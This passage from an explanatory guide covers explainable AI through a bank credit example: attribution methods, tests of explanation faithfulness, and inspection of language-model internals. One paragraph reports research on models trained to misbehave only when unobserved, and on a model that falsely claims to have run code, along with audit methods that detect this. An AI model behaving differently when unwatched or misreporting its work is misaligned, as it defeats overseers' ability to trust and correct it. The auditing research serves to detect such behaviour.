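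Suppose the bank instead compares Keller with applicants who have also missed payments recently. The network's average estimate for them is 0.30. It becomes 0.36 with Keller's debts, 0.32 with her missed payments, and 0.40 with both. Debts add 0.06 or 0.08, depending on the order, and missed payments add 0.02 or 0.04. Averaging over the two orders gives shares of 0.07 for debts and 0.03 for missed payments, so the leading reason has changed even though Keller and the network are the same.

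Both calculations are correct. The first explains why Keller is riskier than the average applicant, and the second explains why she is riskier than other people who have missed payments. The second comparison is a poor choice for a refusal letter because that group's average risk is already above the bank's 20% limit, so it can't show what separates her from people who got loans.

Sudjianto and Burakov found that the choice of comparison group often changes the leading reason for a refusal in simulated credit data. They first compared each refused applicant with 50 people drawn at random from those whose estimated risk was just low enough to pass. Using the 50 people from that group who were most similar to the applicant changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. Replacing the fitted model with the true risks, which they knew because they had simulated the data, changed it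 for only about 7%.

One applicant had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53% of her credit limit. Compared with the random group, her late payments contributed 1.87 to her log-odds and her use of credit contributed −0.07. The 50 people most similar to her had all paid late too, but on average they used only 27% of their limits. Compared with them, her use of credit contributed 1.14 and her late payments 0.61. The researchers chose this case because the change was especially large, so it is not typical.

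In studies of real loan data, explanations also changed with the comparison group. Merrick and Taly examined a high-income borrower who would have been rejected by a model trained on data from the American lender Lending Club. When they compared him with all applicants, his credit score, income and debt ratio each contributed 0.00. When they compared him with accepted applicants, these factors contributed 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts was the leading reason in both comparisons, but a list of the top four reasons would have differed. Woźnica and colleagues found that monthly income mattered most for one borrower when they compared him with everyone or with people who had repaid. When they compared him with defaulters, late payments and use of credit mattered more.

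A larger sample does not solve this problem. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that a different background dataset changes the quantity the software estimates. Differences between samples from the same population matter much less. In *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021), a random sample, a set of cluster centres and the full training data gave very similar Shapley values for a house-price model.

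Even with a suitable group, the average can mislead. Merrick and Taly explained a model's prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in a certain hour. On average, the time of day contributed only 3 rentals when the hour was compared with the whole dataset. Yet it had the largest effect in over 60% of the comparisons with single reference cases, raising the prediction in some and lowering it in others, so the effects cancelled out. With a sample of 100 reference cases, the estimate was −10, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. A bank can calculate such intervals with little extra computation, because it already has the separate result for each reference applicant.

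The bank therefore has to justify its reference group and record it. For a refusal, people who only just qualified are a sensible choice, because Keller wants to know what separates her from them. But both of Sudjianto and Burakov's groups fit that description, so the record has to be more specific. It should state which applicants the group includes, from which dates, how many there are, how the software selects them, and how it fills in unknown facts. The bank should set these rules before it explains any refusals, so that an employee can't try several groups and send the least embarrassing reason. The bank would also be wise to repeat the calculation with a second reasonable group and, if the leading reason changes, give both reasons in the letter.

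### Gradients for networks and images

A *saliency map* is a heat map that shows how sensitive the predicted class's score is to each pixel. The computer calculates a gradient for each pixel, which is how fast the score would change as that pixel changed, and displays the gradient's size. This takes one extra calculation, working backwards through the network. Attack programs also use gradients, but to alter the image.

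A gradient-based saliency map shows where a model's score is sensitive to small changes in the input, which may differ from what made the score high. Suppose the score rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for larger inputs. If the input is 2, the gradient is zero, even though the input produced the whole score.

*Integrated gradients*, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), solves this problem. The developer chooses a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image. The software moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input $x$, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies it by the distance each input value has moved:

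$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the whole score. With several inputs, their shares add up to the difference between the output for $x$ and the output for the baseline. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the method's inventors found 20 to 300 steps along the path enough to bring the result within 5% of the exact integral. The bank could use this method for its network but not for boosted trees, whose output changes in jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

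The baseline has the same role as the reference group. With a black baseline, $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for every black pixel, so these pixels get no credit even if the network depends on them. For example, the gap between the bones in a knee X-ray is dark, so if a network graded arthritis by the width of that gap, the gap would get almost no credit in the map.

The inventors of integrated gradients claimed that it was the only method that satisfied their axioms, but other researchers found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) has since given four sets of axioms, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies within a class of methods. These results don't help a developer choose the baseline.

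The bank's language model is harder to explain because its inputs are tokens and its output is a whole text. An exact Shapley calculation for a statement of 2,000 tokens would need $2^{2000}$ combinations. The bank can instead treat each transaction as one input and explain a single fact in the summary, such as total monthly debts. It can then delete one transaction at a time and check whether that fact changes, running each version several times because the answers may vary between runs.

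### Changes that would reverse the decision

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the input that would have led to a different decision. If a model rejects an application, for example, a program searches for the most similar application that the model would accept. The most similar one usually changes every fact slightly, so developers often add a penalty for each fact changed. DiCE, a common program, returns several different suggestions.

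Under the bank's readable formula, Keller would qualify with debts of 30% of income instead of 40%, five more years in her job, or one fewer missed payment. The program can't calculate which change is smallest until someone specifies how many years in a job are equivalent to ten percentage points of debt. Someone also has to specify what Keller can change. She can't undo a missed payment, but the bank counts only the past two years, so the older one will eventually stop counting. Waiting may be her easiest option, but a program wouldn't find it unless its developer had included the passage of time.

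Nair and colleagues mention two more difficulties. First, the bank estimated the boundary between acceptance and refusal from data, so the boundary's position is uncertain. With debts of 30%, Keller would only just qualify, and the next retraining could easily put her above the limit again. The bank should suggest a change that leaves some margin and make clear that it applies to the current model. Second, the nearest accepted point differs for each applicant, which can make the explanations hard to defend when customers compare their letters.

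### Short rules

The *Anchors* method finds a short rule under which the model nearly always makes the same decision. For Keller, the program starts with an empty rule and tries adding each fact about her as a condition. For each resulting rule, it generates altered applicants who satisfy the rule and counts how often the model refuses them. It tests the more promising rules on more applicants, and keeps adding conditions until the share of refusals reaches a target such as 95%.

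Suppose the program first finds the rule "at least two missed payments, and debts of at least 40% of income". Under the bank's formula, an applicant who barely meets both conditions but has ten years in the job would get a loan, so the rule may miss the target. Adding "at most nine years in the job" makes the rule exact, because the lowest possible estimate under all three conditions is 21.4%. For the network, the program would have to rely on its sample. A loan officer can apply such a rule to the next applicant, but Keller can't tell from it which condition she should try to escape.

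### Scoring the methods against the AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, compared ten methods that work with any model. They chose methods that at least ten of 30 recent surveys mentioned, and scored each from 1 to 5 on seven properties:

| Method | Stable | Resists attack | Brief | Detailed | Cites no irrelevant facts | Misses no relevant facts | Complete |
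|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree that imitates the model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| RuleFit (rules from many trees) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| RuleSHAP (RuleFit guided by SHAP) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Partial dependence | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| ICE | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| LIME | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| SHAP | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Anchors | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
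| CEM (facts that must be present or absent) | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| DiCE | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The first two properties measure robustness, the next two complexity and the last three faithfulness. A legal expert on the team then judged which properties each provision of the Act requires. For Article 86, on explanations to affected people, the expert judged that an explanation must cite no irrelevant facts, omit no relevant ones, be stable and be brief. Resistance to attack also counts, at half weight. On these properties, SHAP scores 1.0 for faithfulness (5 out of 5), 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for brevity, an average of 0.80. Anchors comes second with 0.68. By the same formula, LIME would get 0.40.

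Before calculating the scores, Sovrano and colleagues excluded methods of the wrong scope or stage. An explanation under Article 86 concerns one decision the bank has already made, so they excluded partial dependence. The technical documentation under Annex IV must describe the whole model in advance, so they excluded LIME, Anchors, CEM and DiCE, which each need an actual case to explain. SHAP qualifies for both because a developer can combine its shares over many cases into an overall summary. It has the highest total for Annex IV (0.76, ahead of RuleSHAP with 0.73) and for the provider's information to deployers and human oversight under Articles 13 and 14 (0.84).

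This filter is open to dispute. LIME's original paper includes a procedure for picking representative cases whose explanations, taken together, are meant to help people judge the whole model. If combining many cases qualifies SHAP for Annex IV, it could arguably qualify LIME too, although LIME would still rank near the bottom because of its low scores.

The scores are expert judgements based on published studies. ChatGPT produced the first draft, and the researchers reviewed the literature and changed every score. They state that the scores are meaningful only relative to the other methods in the study, and that a high total does not prove compliance. They found that the top methods stayed the same when they changed the legal weights by up to 0.2, but this does not test the scores themselves. SHAP's two scores of five apply to exact calculations, and the researchers accept that approximations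 can be less faithful. If both were fours, SHAP's total for Annex IV would fall to 0.71, behind RuleSHAP.

SHAP's stability score of 4 also assumes a fixed model and input, and doesn't reflect the effect of the reference group. The bank can use the study to draw up a shortlist, but it still has to justify its settings and test the explanations on its own model.

The bank could match methods to questions as follows:

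| Question | Method | Main audience | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does the estimate change with one fact? | Partial dependence or accumulated local effects; ICE for differences between people | Developer, validator | One run per applicant and value, such as 20,000 for 1,000 applicants and 20 values |
| What matters for small changes around this case? | LIME | Developer | Often thousands of runs; repeated runs to check stability |
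| Why is this estimate higher than the reference group's? | Shapley values | Validator, loan officer; the applicant, once in plain words | $2^M$ runs per reference applicant if exact; fewer with sampling |
| Where in the image is the score sensitive? | Saliency map | Developer | One gradient calculation |
| Which inputs moved the network's output away from the baseline? | Integrated gradients | Developer, medical specialist | 20 to 300 gradient calculations |
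| What would have changed the decision? | Counterfactual | Applicant | A search for each applicant; staff time to decide which changes are realistic |
| When does the model nearly always decide this way? | Anchors | Loan officer | Many runs per rule; the rule may differ between runs |

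## Testing whether an explanation can be trusted

If the bank explains its network's refusals with Shapley values, the software will produce three plausible numbers for every applicant, even if it contains a bug or explains last year's version of the network. The bank should therefore try to show that an explanation is wrong before putting it in a refusal letter or the technical documentation. The six tests below check for different faults, but an explanation could pass all of them and still be unfaithful.

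### Randomise the weights

An explanation of what a network has learned should change when that learning is erased. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another, and recalculated the saliency maps at each step. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until they had memorised over 95% of the labels, and compared the resulting maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

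Maps from plain gradients changed substantially when the weights were randomized, as did those from GradCAM, which uses the gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided BackProp, which discards negative gradients as it works backwards through the network, produced almost the same maps with trained and random weights. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using any model. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several layers had random weights, but the signs of the values were scrambled.

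The same illusion can occur with credit data. Suppose Keller's missed payments are two standard deviations above the average and her debts half a standard deviation above it. In a linear formula, each fact's Shapley value is its weight times its difference from the average, so missed payments will usually get the larger share even if the weights are random. But the sign will be wrong half the time. The bank should therefore compare the signed shares from many random networks, not just how the facts rank.

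*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the test's result depends on the task, which makes it harder to interpret. If a photograph contains one object, a correct map and an outline of the object look alike. The researchers therefore built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, Guided BackProp highlighted the right object and passed the test. Researchers still use the original test. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, an image transformer's maps changed greatly when its weights were randomised. Passing the test shows only that an explanation depends on the weights in some way, though a failure is still a reason to investigate the method.

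### Repeat the calculation

Methods that sample can give a different answer each time. Keller's exact shares in the two-fact example were 0.16 for missed payments and 0.12 for debts. If sampling adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.03 to each share, the method will rank them in the wrong order in about 17% of runs, or about 3% with four times as many samples. The bank's network has only three inputs, so the software can avoid this error by running all eight combinations of known and unknown facts.

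*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measured how much Kernel SHAP and LIME explanations vary when the methods are rerun on unchanged inputs, then tested the effect of grouping a numerical feature, age, into bands. The grouping changed the predicted class in only 0.8% to 5.8% of cases, but it materially changed the SHAP attributions in a large majority. The overall ranking of features barely changed, and rerunning LIME changed its ranking more than the grouping did. So the bank can't assume that stable decisions come with stable explanations. It should also check whether the leading reason stays the same when Keller's debts rise from 40% to 41% of income.

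Retraining a model can also change its explanations. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) report in *The Attribution Impossibility* that SHAP rankings were unstable across retrained models in 68% of 77 public datasets. Two strongly correlated facts, such as income and the debt-to-income ratio, can swap places in the ranking because either lets the model predict almost equally well. The preprint misdescribes an earlier theorem by other researchers, so the 68% needs independent confirmation. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the attributions from at least 25 retrained models. An average would suit a general description of the bank's modelling method, but Keller's letter has to explain the specific network used to refuse her.

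### Compare different methods

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. It also compares six methods on four datasets. For a neural network that predicted the risk of reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for multiple defendants. Disagreement tended to be stronger on German credit data, which had 20 features, than on the reoffending data, which had seven.

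They proposed several measures of agreement because two methods can agree on which facts matter but not on their order or direction. The table shows how this happens by comparing the gradient of the bank's logistic formula with Keller's Shapley values, calculated against all applicants.

| Fact | Gradient of the log-odds | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | +5 | +0.50 |
| Missed payments | +0.8 | +1.28 |
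| Years in job | −0.1 | +0.10 |

Debts and missed payments are the top two in both columns, so agreement on the set is 100%, but their order is reversed. The columns also have opposite signs for time in the job. Neither sign is wrong, because another year in the job would lower Keller's estimate, while having been there for less time than the average applicant raises it.

Disagreement between the two methods is therefore evidence of a fault only after the bank has checked that both measure the same thing, on the same scale and with the same reference group. A more recent credit study, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features, but LIME's top feature, home ownership, ranked eleventh under SHAP. If a bank's letters to applicants gave the top feature as the main reason for a decision, that reason would depend on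 which method the bank used.

Agreement between explanation methods is also weak evidence that an explanation can be trusted, since two methods can share a flaw. Methods may also agree because developers trained the model to make them agree; *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something to adjust during training. When methods disagreed, the practitioners in Krishna and colleagues' online study had no established way to choose between them. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

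### Change the facts that the explanation names

If missed payments were the main reason for a refusal, changing them should lower the estimated risk more than changing another fact. The bank can take 1,000 refusals, replace the leading reason in each with values from people who qualified, and count how many refusals turn into loans. It should then repeat the test with a randomly chosen fact. If replacing the leading reason reverses 600 refusals and replacing a random fact reverses 580, the explanation is barely better than a random choice at identifying what led to the refusals.

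However, removing a fact creates inputs the model has never seen. A black square in the middle of a photograph may confuse a classifier, whatever the square covers. Similarly, if the bank deletes one transaction from a statement, the running balances no longer add up, and the language model's summary might change for that reason. The bank should recalculate the balances before it runs the model again.

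Remove and Retrain, a method from Hooker and colleagues, avoids such inputs by training a new model without the features being tested. But that tests a different model from the one in use. If the bank removed the debt ratio but kept income and loan size, the new model could largely reconstruct the ratio from them, and accuracy would barely fall even if the original network had relied on the ratio heavily.

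How a test replaces facts can also favour one explanation method. Shapley values are calculated by swapping in values from a reference group, so they will tend to do well on a test that does the same. The bank should also test a second kind of change, such as one fewer missed payment.

### Check for manipulation

A dishonest or careless developer can produce a biased model whose explanations make it look unbiased. Slack and colleagues demonstrated this for LIME and SHAP in 2020, and Huang and Hooker describe a similar result for partial dependence plots in insurance pricing. After they modified the model, the plot for drivers' age looked neutral, but the model's predictions for real policyholders stayed largely the same.

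They recommend examining the model's outputs for real groups of customers. For the bank, this means comparing refusal rates and errors for groups such as employees and freelancers, as well as reading the attributions. An auditor needs the decisions on real applications and each applicant's group. To check the explanations themselves, the auditor also needs to run the model, choose the reference group, and confirm that the version being explained is the one that makes the decisions.

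Collecting explanations from outside a model is a poor substitute for examining the model itself. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) shows that auditors who can only request decisions and explanations and check whether they are consistent may need an impractically large number of requests, particularly for models with many inputs.

### Explain a model whose reasons are known

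The bank can test the explanation software on its logistic formula, a model whose reasons are already known. If the software doesn't return 1.28, 0.5 and 0.1 for Keller, it has a bug or the wrong reference group. This test takes minutes and would catch many ordinary mistakes.

A harder test is to train a network on invented loans in which only missed payments affect default, then check whether the explanation software assigns almost no influence to the other facts. The network might have learned a false pattern, so the bank should first vary each fact directly to see which ones the network uses. Two theoretical results also show that success on simple models is limited evidence that the software will work on complicated ones.

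### What a Shapley value leaves open

Suppose two networks estimate an applicant's risk from debts alone. Both estimate a 25% risk for someone whose debts take 40% of income, and both average 12% over the reference group, so the Shapley value for debts is 13 points in each. But if this applicant pays off some debt, the estimate falls in one network and rises in the other. The averages can still match because the networks also differ at other debt levels. The applicant therefore can't tell from the Shapley value whether paying off debt would lower the estimate.

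Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version. Take any rule that uses the attribution for one case to guess how the model behaves when one feature changes nearby. Its sensitivity is the chance that it detects a certain behaviour when it is present, and its specificity the chance that it correctly reports the alternative, both for the worst possible model. Then

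$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

which a coin toss also achieves. The theorem has conditions:

- The shares add up to the whole difference from the baseline, and in a purely additive model each feature's share depends only on its own curve. SHAP and integrated gradients both qualify.
- The possible models include ones that combine the behaviour in question with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere, as most neural networks can.
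- The reference group includes cases outside the neighbourhood of interest.
- The user knows nothing else about the model.

The researchers also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, one of them on credit approval, and measured each network's true behaviour by changing its inputs. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but on images no method clearly beat guessing.

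Defenders of SHAP can fairly reply that it was never meant to answer this question. A positive share for debts means that debts raised the estimate relative to the reference group, and that remains true. But people do use the shares to answer this question. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival measure.

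The bank can avoid the theorem's limit by knowing more about its model. If it can prove that the network's estimate never falls as debts rise, it knows the direction of the effect. It can also skip the attribution and test the effect directly by changing the input and rerunning the model. In the paper's example, with ten features and a limit on how steeply the model can change, about 20,000 runs detect a small effect over 90% of the time. Checking the effect of one applicant's missed payments takes only a few runs.

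Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced it. By this definition, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees in general but informative about shallow ones, and counterfactuals become informative when the model's Lipschitz constant is limited. They doubt that current local explanations could satisfy Article 86 of the AI Act unless the provider also discloses limits like these.

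That legal conclusion seems too strong. A counterfactual can still answer Keller's question about her own refusal, even if it reveals little about the network as a whole. The results are a better argument against using a few local explanations to describe the whole model in the technical documentation.

### Explanations that come with a proof

A *logic-based explanation* is a smallest set of facts that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are. Suppose an applicant with five missed payments and debts of 50% of income has just started a job. The bank's formula gives him log-odds of 2.5, so the bank refuses him. His missed payments and new job guarantee the refusal, because even with no debts his estimate would still be 50%. If job lengths can go up to 40 years, no other smallest set guarantees the refusal, so his debts are *irrelevant* in this logical sense.

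His Shapley values against all applicants are 3.68 for missed payments, 1.0 for debts and 0.6 for the new job. So an irrelevant fact ranks above a relevant one, and a letter based on these values might lead him to pay off his debts, which alone could not get him the loan.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, argue that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed as explanations because they can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. They give a decision tree with four yes-or-no features, in which the irrelevant feature has a Shapley value of 0.17 and each relevant one has −0.12. They also checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four such features, and in 62% of them an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such functions exist for any number of features.

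The problem would occur less often in practice than these counts suggest. The irrelevant feature had the largest Shapley value in only 1,664 of about a million pairs of function and input, and most of the functions do not resemble a trained credit model. The two methods also measure different things, because Shapley values average over many combinations of facts, while logical relevance concerns what could change this one decision.

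Logical relevance also depends on a hidden setting, in this case the range of job lengths the bank allows. If the bank caps job lengths at 35 years instead of 40, the second applicant's missed payments and debts together also guarantee the refusal, so his debts become relevant, but his Shapley values don't change. The critics proposed their own fix, a new definition of SHAP scores, in *The Explanation Game -- Rekindled* (2025). In 2026 they still maintained that the usual definition lacks rigour and can mislead (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*).

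To find a logic-based explanation, the software drops one fact at a time and uses a verifier to try to prove that the decision can't change. If the proof succeeds, the fact stays out; otherwise, the software restores it. This takes one proof attempt per fact, which is easy for the bank's small network. The method works on larger models only if verifiers can handle them, which rules out the bank's language model. The proofs are harder than the usual robustness proofs for photographs because a dropped fact can take any value, not just one close to the original.

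A proof may also be unhelpful. For Keller, with two missed payments, a large enough change to any one of the three facts would reverse the refusal, so the only explanation is the complete list. The bank can't use that list to decide which reasons to put first in her letter.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

A faithful explanation can still make a loan officer's decisions worse. Krishna and colleagues summarise two older studies. In one, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that supposedly interpretable models can make people worse at detecting and correcting the models' mistakes. In the other, Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists understood common interpretability tools poorly and couldn't use them effectively for debugging.

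The bank should test how explanations affect its own officers' decisions. It could give the officers 40 past applications, ten of which have badly wrong estimates, and show the explanations to a randomly chosen half of them. It should count both the errors they catch and the good estimates they overrule. If both groups catch six of the ten errors, but officers with explanations overrule nine of the 30 good estimates and the others overrule only three, the explanations have made the officers' decisions worse.

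### The tests in the credit case

The pass marks below are invented, and the bank should again fix its own in advance.

| Test | What the bank does | Result that needs action |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Explains 100 refusals with the real network and with 100 random ones | Signed shares are similar |
| Repetition | Calculates exact shares, then moves each debt ratio by one point | The leading reason changes in more than 5 of 100 letters |
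| Comparison | Compares the shares with the effect of changing one fact at a time | The leading reasons differ and nobody can say why |
| Changed facts | Replaces the leading reason with values from people who qualified | It reverses few more refusals than a random fact does |
| Manipulation | Recalculates the explanations from the live version; compares outcomes by group | Shares don't match, or a group's refusals have no explanation |
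| Known reasons | Runs the same software on the logistic formula | Any difference beyond rounding |

If the software fails on the logistic formula, the bank should fix it before running anything else. If two facts are nearly tied as the main reason, the letter can again give both. But if changing the supposed main reason rarely affects the decision, the bank has no reliable reasons to give, and it should use the readable model for refusals until it has them.

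## Inspecting the inside of a language model

If the explanations of its credit network fail those tests, the bank can go back to the readable formula. No short formula can summarise bank statements, so the bank has no such fallback for the language model that does this.

Suppose Keller's statement contains the line "direct debit returned unpaid", but the summary reports no missed payments. The bank deletes the line, reruns the model and gets the same summary, so feature attribution gives the line a share of zero. That share is correct, but it doesn't show whether the model failed to recognise a returned debit as a missed payment or recognised it and left it out. The bank could fix the first fault by explaining such phrases in the prompt, and the second by asking explicitly for missed payments. Attribution also explains one output at a time, so it can't reveal behaviour that appears only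 with statements nobody has tried.

To tell the two faults apart, someone has to examine the numbers the model calculates between input and output. The bank can do this itself if the model's developer has published the weights. Otherwise it needs the vendor's help.

For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the *residual stream*, which every layer reads and adds to. The smaller Olmo 3 model has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token, so a statement of 2,000 tokens produces about 262 million numbers, called activations. Most methods assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists, which is itself a list of 4,096 numbers. To measure how strongly a concept is present in a token, the software multiplies each of the token's activations at a given layer by the matching number in the direction and adds up the results.

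### Linear probes

A *linear probe* is a logistic regression on a model's activations. To build one, the bank collects 1,000 statements, half of them with a returned payment, and runs the language model on each. It records the activations $h$ at one layer, for example at the last token, and fits weights $w$ and a constant $c$ so that the log-odds, $w\cdot h + c$, are high for statements with a returned payment and low for the others. Fitting the probe doesn't change the language model. A high probability for Keller's statement would suggest that the model detected the missed payment but left it out.

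With 4,096 weights and only 1,000 examples, a probe can fit almost any labels, even random ones, so the bank has to test it on new statements. Some should describe missed payments in different words. Others should use "returned" in another sense, such as a refund for returned shoes, to check whether the probe has learned only the word.

Even an accurate probe may detect information that the model encodes but doesn't use, as Gurnee and colleagues (2026) note in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. To check, a researcher removes the probe's direction from the activations while the model runs:

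$$h' = h - \frac{w\cdot h}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

This makes $w \cdot h'$ zero. If the summaries then stop reporting missed payments but still give the right total debts, the model probably relies on that direction. Removing a random direction should have no such effect.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only a concept that somebody has already named and labelled. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) looks for concepts without labels. It is a small network that rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. For a model with 4,096 numbers per token, the dictionary might hold 65,000 directions, called features, of which perhaps 50 are active at once. The SAE calculates the strengths $f$ of the features and rebuilds the activations from them:

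$$f = \max(0,\, W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d$$

Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises active features, so the SAE uses few of them. Developers also fix the length of each dictionary direction, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty just by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction.

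The penalty makes the SAE understate how strong features are. Suppose one feature is active and its correct strength is 2. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the loss $(2-f)^2 + 0.5f$ is smallest at $f = 1.75$. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, reduced this distortion by calculating which features are active separately from how strong they are.

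The SAE numbers its features but doesn't label them, so a person or another language model reads the texts that activate a feature most and guesses a label, such as "failed payment". To test the label, a researcher raises the feature's strength or sets it to zero and checks whether the output changes as the label predicts. Good reconstruction doesn't prove that the features are the right ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), SAEs trained on artificial data with known true features recovered only 9% of those features.

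### Activation patching

*Activation patching* shows where in a model a piece of information matters. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a statement with a returned debit and the same statement with a paid one. (The two lines should have the same number of tokens, so that everything after them stays aligned.) The researcher then repeats the second run, but at one layer and token overwrites the activations with those from the first run. The share of the difference that this restores is

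$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{paid}}{\text{returned} - \text{paid}}$$

Suppose the model has written "Missed payments:" and is about to write a number. Its score for "1" minus its score for "0" is 2 with the returned debit and −3 with the paid one. If the patch raises this difference from −3 to 1, it restores four of the five points, or 80%.

This result shows that the copied activations are enough to change the answer. To learn whether they are necessary, the researcher copies in the other direction and checks whether the "1" disappears. The "1" may remain because other parts of the model can carry the same information. Patching also shows where information is but not what it is, since the copied activations contain everything that differs between the two statements at that point. Testing every layer and token would take 64,000 runs for one statement, so researchers often use gradients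 to estimate the effects, then run the actual patch where the estimates are largest.

### Attribution graphs

An *attribution graph* is a diagram of how a model produced one output. Its nodes are sparse features, and its arrows show how much each feature contributed to later ones. To draw it, researchers replace parts of the model with sparse features that imitate them. They also freeze attention at its values for that prompt, which makes the remaining effects simple to add up. If a feature for "debit returned" has a strength of 2, and each unit adds 0.4 to a feature for "missed payment", the arrow between them has a weight of 0.8. They delete weak arrows, then suppress a feature in the original model to test whether later features change as expected from the diagram.

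Because attention is frozen, the graph can't show why the model attended to one line of the statement rather than another. It also covers only one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in 2025 that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *Investing in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness* (2026) still lists scaling such methods to the largest models as a significant challenge.

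### Comparing two versions

When the vendor updates the language model, the bank wants to know what else has changed. One method is to run both versions on the same texts and subtract one version's activations from the other's. Minder and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), tested this on models that had extra training on one narrow subject. A language-model agent given the activation differences inferred the subject more accurately than agents that could only prompt the models. Such narrow training leaves clearer traces than a general update would.

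*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) compares how easily models learn a suspected behaviour. The researchers train a copy of each model on blatant examples of the behaviour, changing only a small, random share of the adjustable weights. They divide the copy's score for the behaviour by the score after training all of those weights. A ratio near 1 suggests that the model already had the behaviour, so little change was needed to bring it out.

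Kane and colleagues trained five models to misbehave only when the prompt implied that nobody would review the answers. Limited training distinguished these models from harmless ones, usually most clearly when it changed 3% to 10% of the weights, whereas ten kinds of prompt-based attack did not. In a published model, Qwen3.6-35B, changing 5% of the weights gave a ratio of 0.64 for falsely claiming to have run code and zero for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. An earlier search by other researchers had found prompts that triggered the false claims but none that triggered the other two behaviours. The auditor still has to guess the behaviour before testing for it, and they did not compare their method with simpler ones in a realistic audit.

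### Describing activations in words

Reading lists of features and arrows takes expertise, so researchers have built tools that produce words. The simplest, the *logit lens*, takes activations from a middle layer and applies the model's last step, which converts them into scores for the next token. It works poorly in early layers, where the model stores information in a different format.

Gurnee and colleagues correct for this with the *Jacobian lens*. For each layer $\ell$, they calculate how a small change in the activations at one token would alter the final layer's activations at that token and all later ones. They average this over 1,000 prompts:

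$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}} \quad \text{for } t' \ge t$$

Multiplying a token's activations by $J_\ell$ and then applying the last step gives a ranked list of words those activations tend to make the model write, now or later. For Keller's statement, "missed" or "unpaid" might rank high at the returned debit even if neither appears in the summary.

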